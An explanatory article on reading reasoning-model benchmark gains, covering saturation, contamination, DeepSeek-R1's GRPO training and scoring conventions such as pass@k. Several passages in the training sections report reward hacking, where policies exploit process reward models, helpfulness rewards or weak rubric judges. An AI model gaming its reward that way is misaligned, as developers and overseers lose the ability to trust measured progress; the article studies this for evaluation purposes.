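# How to read the benchmark gains of reasoning models: saturation and contamination

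## What a reported benchmark gain consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and a benchmark gain is the difference between two such scores, usually a new model's minus an older one's. Many of the largest recent gains come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits these models with much of the improvement in mathematics, coding and science during 2025.

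The Chinese company DeepSeek is a convenient example because it published so much detail. It released a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the following month. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 59.1% to 71.5%, or about 25 more correct answers. On problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the estimated rating rose from 1134, higher than 58.7% of human competitors, to 2029, higher than 96.3%.

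The figures suggest that R1 is better at science and far better at programming, and that may well be right. But longer answers, easier marking or a leaked test could produce the same figures.

### Terms

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to continue the text it receives, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Pre-training on that body of text produces a base model. Post-training follows, and consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes on the way to an answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. V3 and R1 have the same base model, so any difference between their scores comes from post-training or from how DeepSeek tested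 them.

A test item is one question or task in a benchmark. The answer key holds the correct answers or, in programming, the test cases that submitted code must pass. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. DeepSeek therefore reports pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. For GPQA Diamond, it estimated pass@1 by sampling 64 answers to each question and averaging the results.

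Saturation and contamination both make a benchmark less useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when scores are close to the highest yet observed and no longer reliably distinguish the top models. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, answers or close equivalents appear in a model's training data.

### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks matter most for the gains of reasoning models. The scores below are DeepSeek's own, where it gave any.

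| Benchmark | What it contains | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions from many academic fields | – | – |
| Codeforces | Contest programming problems; the result is a rating on the scale the site uses for people | 1134 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming problems with dates attached, so that testers can pick recent ones | 36.2% | 65.9% |
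| AIME 2024 | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students with numerical answers | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| FrontierMath | Original mathematics problems, far harder than those in MATH-500 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in real software projects, which the model must repair | 42.0% | 49.2% |

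GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. Researchers introduced Humanity's Last Exam after earlier tests became too easy for the leading models, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). FrontierMath scores need a tier and version label because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* has separate entries for Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, each in an old and a revised version.

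The percentage scores in the table rose by between 7 points (MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified) and 41 points (AIME 2024). The table compares the same two models on every test, so a figure for the gain from R1's training is incomplete without the name of the test.

### What the gain is measured from

A gain also depends on which two models are compared, and V3 is a poor starting point because it had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues add that DeepSeek used reasoning text from R1 to fine-tune V3. If so, V3's 59.1% already reflects some of R1's skill, and the 12.4-point gain understates the effect of the reasoning training. The base model would be a cleaner starting point, but DeepSeek gave no GPQA Diamond score for it.

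The size of a gain depends just as much on which model is taken as the "after". DeepSeek also trained a model called R1-Zero from the same base, using reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives stage-by-stage results, in which R1-Zero scores 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than R1, but only 1444 on Codeforces. Measured from V3, the gain is 16.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 310 rating points on Codeforces for R1-Zero, and 12.4 points and 895 rating points for R1.

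Even for a single model, the baseline score can vary widely with how it is measured. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from writing out their reasoning, using two baselines. In the first, they asked for only the final answer. In the second, they began the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH-500 questions over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. The gains differed because the model, when asked for only the answer, still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions, and every long reply in a checked sample contained a reasoning step.

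V3 was probably also told to reason step by step on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek took its prompts for that test from the same public framework as its prompts for MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the MMLU prompt includes that instruction. If so, the 12.4 points are the difference between short reasoning on request and long reasoning after training, not between no reasoning and reasoning.

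### Six possible sources

At least six things can raise a score from one model to the next: better reasoning, more computation per answer, more favorable scoring, chance, familiarity with the type of task, and exposure to the test items. Several can contribute at once.

Developers usually want a gain to show better reasoning, meaning that the model now finds solutions it would have missed before, by steps that would also work on other problems. This is hard to observe directly. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. The increase shows a change in style, and perhaps in method, but a model can write "wait" without catching an error. In practice, most of the evidence for better reasoning comes from ruling out other explanations for the gain.

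More computation per answer is the easiest of those to see. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. R1 wrote about twelve times as much, which matters to anyone paying by the token. Simple ways of giving GPT-4o more computation apparently don't close the gap. When DeepSeek sampled 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME 2024 problem and took the most common one, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 seems to have learned how to use the extra text, which makes it hard to separate thinking better from thinking longer.

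The way a benchmark is scored can produce a gain without any change in ability. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that runs benchmarks, gives no credit for a reply that lacks the required answer line, and some models have scored below random guessing as a result. A later model that had learned only the format would score higher without knowing any more science. This probably does not explain R1's gain over V3, because V3 scored slightly higher than R1 (86.1% against 83.3%) on IF-Eval, a test of following format instructions. Prompts and sampling settings also differ between laboratories, so Epoch AI compares developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its standardised runs.

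Chance affects a score because answers are sampled randomly and because the test has few questions. DeepSeek's 64 repetitions reduce the noise from sampling but not the noise from the small number of questions. If a model would solve 65% of an endless supply of similar questions, its score on a 198-question test will differ from 65% by more than 3.4 points about one time in three. A gain of 12.4 points is well above that noise, but a gain of 2 points would not be. On a 15-question AIME paper, a single problem is worth 6.7 points.

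Familiarity with the type of task is harder to judge, because it is partly a real skill. R1's reinforcement learning included contest programming problems, with a reward for code that passed the test cases, and its Codeforces rating rose sharply. But R1 gained only 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which also tests programming. DeepSeek attributes this to having applied very little reinforcement learning to software engineering. A reader who took the Codeforces rating as a measure of general programming ability would have expected a much larger gain. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications.

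Exposure to the test items may also account for part of a gain. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or reference solution, removing about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. GPQA, released in 2023, is one of them. V3 and R1 would both have been exposed to any test items left in the pre-training text, so some of the effect should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. But some may remain, because a model that reasons for thousands of tokens might benefit more from a partly remembered item.

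### Ceilings hide gains and leaks invent them

Saturation and contamination both make a score misleading, but they distort a gain in different ways.

Score differences between models shrink near a benchmark's maximum, even when the models differ in ability. From V3 to R1, the MMLU score rose by 2.3 points, from 88.5% to 90.8%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, rose by 8.1, from 75.9% to 84.0%. DeepSeek hypothesizes that V3 was already near saturation on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. GPQA Diamond has since approached saturation too. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, lists its top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of one and a half questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so even a much better model could not gain another 12.4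 points.

The differences under the ceiling are real, and there is direct evidence for this. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the researchers kept only correct solutions to easy items, had an AI judge compare them in pairs, and used its verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder items. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. (Judging calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, so this is no dependable replacement for a harder test.)

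Leaked test items can produce a score gap between equally able models. Suppose that V3 and R1 could each solve 59.1% of GPQA Diamond unaided, but that R1's post-training data had contained 60 of the 198 items with their answers, and that R1 reproduced all 60. It would have solved about 35 of those anyway. The other 25 would lift its score to 71.5%, the score reported for R1. DeepSeek's filter makes a word-for-word leak of that size implausible, and this calculation only illustrates how large a leak would be needed to explain the whole gain.

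Contamination can hide a gain if the older model had more exposure to the leaked problems. AIME 2025 took place after R1's training. On its 15 problems, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers (22%) and R1 averaged 11.3 (75%). On the 2024 exam, V3 had scored 39.2% and R1 79.8%, so the gap widened from 41 points to 53 on the new problems. V3 may have benefited more from 2024 problems in its training data, or the 2025 exam may have been harder for it. Either way, this is the best evidence in DeepSeek's results that leaked problems do not explain R1's gain in mathematics.

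Saturation and contamination also need different remedies. Harder questions fix saturation, but they don't help with contamination once they and their answers circulate online. New questions fix contamination but can still be too easy. Repeating the test more times only makes a contaminated score more precise. A single high score can reflect both problems, since leaked questions push models towards the maximum score. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) counted 27 of 52 benchmarks on which at least one model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached 80%, and they consider it generally unknown whether ability or contamination contributed more.

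### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the training, because the developer's account of it shows which tasks the model practised and which data it could have met. The scoring procedure and the margin of error come next, since a gain that disappears under another prompt or falls within that margin needs no deeper explanation. The third step is to check for a ceiling, first in general and then separately for science questions and programming contests, because a percentage of correct answers and a contest rating mislead in different ways. Contamination is fourth and takes more work, as outsiders can rarely search the training data. It is worth asking how much reinforcement learning added to what the base model could already do only if the gain survives all these checks. Testing the model on problems to which nobody has yet published an answer comes last, as the most expensive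 check and the hardest to game.

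## How reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by trial and error on questions with known answers. The model attempted each question many times, a program marked the attempts, and training made attempts like the successful ones more likely. These details matter when reading benchmark scores because they show what the model practised and what counted as success.

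### One training step

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, a group had 16 answers.
2. A program marks each answer. In mathematics, an answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
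3. The procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

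$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones.

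Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, or two errors that happen to cancel, the update reinforces those too. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this kind of reward sparse because it is zero until the last token, and say this makes it difficult to work out which steps deserve the credit. Training has to rely on averages over many answers, where useful steps should appear more often in the correct ones.

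The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. This saves the memory a second model would need, but it requires many more answers per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after the researchers tuned one of PPO's settings.

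### The objective

GRPO turns the advantages into an update by maximising the following quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

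Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is one of the $G$ answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being updated. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable the answer has become since the model wrote it. Without the clipping and the last term, the formula would be the average of the ratio times the advantage, which grows when good answers become more probable and bad ones less probable. This is the form in *DeepSeek-R1*. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* computes a separate ratio for each token and averages over the tokens in the answer.

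Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, and the training procedure split them into 16 smaller batches with one update each. By the last update, the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers. Raising a good answer's ratio above 1 + ε doesn't increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering a bad answer's ratio below 1 − ε.

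The choice of ε affects how much the model can learn from rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example using the common setting of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The clip therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, some of which may be the start of a better approach, so *DAPO* raises the upper margin to 0.28. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. This allows an elevenfold rise and, since a ratio can't be negative, removes the clip's limit on how far the probabilities of tokens in wrong answers can fall. DeepSeek reports that lower values cut off learning from many tokens and that higher ones can make training unstable.

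The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model. It uses an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

If both models give an output the same probability, the penalty is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. If the new model has doubled the probability, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek multiplied this by a β of 0.001, which made the penalty about 0.0002, while advantages were around 1. It also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty was therefore weak, and the model could end up far from where it started. *DAPO* removed the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long reasoning.

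### Questions of middling difficulty

If all 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every answer's reward equals the mean. All the advantages are zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update apart from the small drift penalty. The same happens if all 16 are wrong. In between, the size of the signal depends on the number of correct answers:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of positive advantages |
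|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.9 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

The harder a question is, the more often every attempt in a group fails, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that group. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 19% of groups. If it solves the question 1% of the time, that rises to 85%. Training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model produces one by chance, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability.

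The set of questions of middling difficulty changes as the model improves. In the *DAPO* experiments, the share of questions with only correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer questions in each batch had any effect. The researchers therefore discarded questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. When they added this filter as the last of five changes, the AIME 2024 score rose from 42% to 50%, the largest improvement of the five. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also filters for this reason, explaining that groups of answers with equal rewards shrink the update and make it more sensitive to noise.

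### R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which was trained with only reinforcement learning, is the simplest case. A short prompt template contained instructions to write the reasoning and then the answer, each between set markers. Training used two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or, for programs, whether the code passed test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between its markers, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning said.

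Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The AIME 2024 score rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among several samples. Accuracy improved most on harder problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, it quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%.

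The AIME figure may somewhat overstate R1-Zero's progress, because DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set early in development, when smaller models failed to improve on it and the team moved to larger ones. Using a test for validation doesn't put its answers into the training data, but a developer that chooses its training recipe based on one test tends to end up with a recipe that suits that test.

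The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward was given for length. This was probably because longer attempts were correct more often, so the training reinforced them. Among the words that DeepSeek counted as signs of reflection, "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a form of reflection that the model learned at that stage. But some of the late rise may just come from longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it credits this change with a jump in both score and length.

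The objective can also lengthen answers. The original GRPO formula gives every answer equal weight by averaging over its tokens, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. *DAPO* reports that overlong answers with gibberish and repetition therefore went largely unpunished, and that length grew in a healthier way once every token had equal weight. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show this averaging, so it is unclear how far the effect applies to R1-Zero. Either way, longer answers are weak evidence of better reasoning, much weaker than the rise in accuracy.

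### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at general requests. For R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

The first step was fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. DeepSeek collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero, had human annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. The resulting model was called Dev1.

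DeepSeek then produced Dev2 through reinforcement learning. It used rule-based rewards, much as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered the coding score, but DeepSeek accepted the lower score for the sake of readability.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning to generate several answers to each of a large set of questions, and kept only the correct ones. This yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set to get Dev3.

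The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning questions and general requests, and produced R1. The scores at each point were:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
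| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

R1 scores lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and much higher on Codeforces. R1-Zero and Dev1, the first stage of R1's pipeline, are separate models trained from the same base. From Dev1's 66.1%, the GPQA Diamond score rose at every later stage, so R1 did not lose science ability as it learned to program. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning, which is clearest on AIME, to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Later training made up the loss on AIME, but R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond.

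The final stage is harder to interpret. DeepSeek describes its effect on mathematics and code as marginal, since most of the reasoning training had come earlier, and the gains of 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench fit that description. But the Codeforces rating rose by 283 in the same stage, more than in any other, even though Codeforces and LiveCodeBench both use contest programming problems. A reader who saw only the Codeforces figures would credit the final stage with a much larger effect than DeepSeek does.

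### Why the answers must be checkable

GRPO needs a mark for every answer, and R1-Zero's training produced millions of answers. People can't mark that many, so the questions have to be ones that a program can mark. This largely determines what ends up in the training set. The reasoning questions in R1's reinforcement learning were:

| Subject | Number of questions | How the program marks an answer |
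|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final result with the key |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Runs the code on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the key |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares the chosen option or result with the key |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. The science questions were all multiple choice, like those in GPQA Diamond, and covered the same three sciences. They had four to eight options, and almost half were in chemistry. The programming problems resembled those on Codeforces, and the problems DeepSeek collected for its cold-start data included 5,151 from Codeforces itself. DeepSeek filtered its data for overlap with the test sets, but R1 was still trained heavily on the kinds of task on which it showed its largest gains.

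Developers sometimes rewrite questions to make the answers easier to mark. *DAPO* found that mathematical expressions were hard for a program to compare reliably, so it used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. The idea came from AIME, the test on which the paper reports its results.

How quickly a result can be checked also matters. A bug fix in a real software project can be checked by running tests, but the tests take a long time, and DeepSeek says this is why it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

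A rule that checks only the final answer also can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. If a model can't solve a science question with four options and guesses blindly 16 times, it will be right about 4 times, as in the worked example above. Each lucky guess then gets the same advantage of +1.73 as a sound derivation would. Lucky guesses are much less likely in mathematics, so multiple-choice questions give a noisier signal about reasoning, although they are easy to mark.

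DeepSeek tried grading each step of the reasoning with a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual steps, but abandoned the approach. It was hard to define a step and to tell whether one was right, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

Such exploitation is called reward hacking, and it is the main reason for preferring rules to learned reward models. Helpfulness has no answer key, so for general requests DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with V3 judging which answer in each pair was better. Pan and colleagues explain that such a model becomes unreliable because it learns from a finite set of answers, while training makes the policy's answers less and less like those. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and training favours the answers it overrates.

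An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run with the helpfulness reward in which the reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls. For the final R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

### From o1 to the recipes of 2026

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The December version of o1 had official scores of 79.2% on AIME 2024 and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, and a Codeforces rating of 2061, close to the results R1 later reached. R1 became the usual reference because OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. R1's additional training was also cheap by the field's standards. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost about 294,000 US dollars in total for rented computing time, excluding the base model.

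The recipe proved harder to copy than the published formula suggests. According to *DAPO*, the reports on both o1 and R1 concealed key details. Its plain GRPO run on the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own training of the same base. With the changes to clipping, length penalties, token weights and question filtering, *DAPO* reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek. Training details alone thus raised the score by 20 points, so a reader can infer little about a model's performance from the fact that it was trained with GRPO.

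R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describe later models that call tools while working on mathematics problems. Both use the same group-relative advantage as R1 but leave out the drift penalty. A score from a model with tools measures something different from R1's score, even on the same questions.

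DeepSeek also changed its own recipe for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialist models for different domains, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO, then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning at the end of the earlier pipeline. The company trained three levels of reasoning effort with different length penalties, and the highest level adds an instruction to be as thorough as possible. One model can therefore have three different scores on the same benchmark.

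Training on longer tasks has spread beyond the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek-V4's developers added data from agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, before post-training began. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the pre-training data included records of computer use. It also reports training on sequences of up to a million tokens, with a substantial share of both pre-training and post-training at very long lengths. V3's base model, by contrast, learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, although some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A newer base model may already have had much of the practice that R1 got in post-training, so comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning no longer separates the effects of the two stages as cleanly.

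Developers have also looked for ways to reward answers that no simple rule can grade. The most common is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. A medical answer might earn points for naming the likely diagnosis and more for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct. Rubrics are useful even where an answer key exists. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

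But another language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion. For DeepSeek-V4, the judge is the model being trained, which learns to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek considers the resulting scores highly robust, but the results in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are a reason for caution. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions and compared the judge used in training with stronger judges. With a weak judge, the training reward rose a great deal, but the stronger judges didn't confirm the improvement. One of the weak judge's common errors was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. Better judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using the rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning,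 while judges without it preferred the model from before. If a developer marks a benchmark with the same sort of rubric it used for training, a gain on that benchmark could be of this kind, and only a differently designed test would reveal it.

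## Checking how a score was produced and how uncertain it is

R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond is an average over 64 sampled answers to each question, with no voting, no tools and at most 32,768 tokens per answer. Another procedure could have given the same model a noticeably different score. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* explains that any two scores on one benchmark are hard to compare because testers differ both in how they set up the benchmark and in how they access the model. There are seven things to look up for each score:

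| What to look up | DeepSeek's setting for R1 on GPQA Diamond | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 64 | A single pass gives a much noisier score |
| Voting or selection among samples | None, only averaging | Either can raise the score without further training |
| Token limit | 32,768 | An answer cut off halfway usually counts as wrong |
| Tools | None | A search engine or calculator does part of the work |
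| Prompt template | From the public framework simple-evals | Models do worse with formats they weren't trained on |
| Grader | Compares the chosen option with the key | A strict grader can reject correct answers |
| Conditions for the baseline | Same token limit for V3; published score for o1 | The gain may come from the conditions |

R1's lead over V3 is better supported than its near tie with o1. DeepSeek tested V3 itself, but it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores.

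### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose a model answers each of $N$ questions $k$ times, and $p_{ij}$ is 1 if its $j$-th answer to question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 is the average over all the answers, and some papers call it avg@k:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_{ij}$$

The score by majority vote is called cons@k. Here $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th final answer, and the bracket is 1 if the most common one matches the key and 0 if it doesn't:

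$$\text{cons@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{mode}(a_{i1},\dots,a_{ik}) = \text{key}_i\big]$$

Pass@k gives credit if at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it, the tester samples $n$ answers to a question, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates how often a random choice of $k$ answers would include at least one of them. The benchmark score is the average over all questions of:

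$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, suppose 2 of 16 answers to a question are correct. Pass@1 is 2/16 = 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 answers, and 3,003 of them leave out both correct ones, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. Under a majority vote, the question scores 0 if three of the wrong answers are the same, but 100% if all 14 are different, because the correct answer is then the most common.

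Pass@k fairly represents what a user gets only if the user can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. A programmer can sometimes do that by running tests, but someone with a hard chemistry question usually can't.

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with single answers and 86.7% by majority vote, a difference of 8.8 points with no extra training. R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. Comparing R1-Zero's vote with R1's single answers would put R1-Zero 6.9 points ahead, although R1 leads by 1.9 when both give single answers. The chart in *DeepSeek-R1* labels the vote as one among 16 answers, while the description of the test setup gives 64, so the vote took at least 16 times as much computation as a single answer.

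### Token limits and equal computation

A token limit affects the score only if answers run into it. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. In another, with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none and made one wrong. But the right limit depends on the task. On AIME 2024, half the answers from an updated version of R1 were longer than 16,276 tokens, so a limit of 4,096 would have cut off most of its work.

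Tight token limits favour models that write little. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the limit for six reasoning models in steps from 256,000 tokens to 1,000. Accuracy fell substantially, but less for models with concise reasoning. A model's usual output length predicted its loss of accuracy better than its accuracy without a limit did. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens, and the models' ranking changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. Those limits are far below what developers normally use for reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about rankings at 32,768 tokens.

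The number of tokens a model wrote is a more informative measure of the computation it used than its token limit. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium reasoning setting used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. Accuracy rose sharply when the testers switched reasoning on and only slightly when they raised the limit further.

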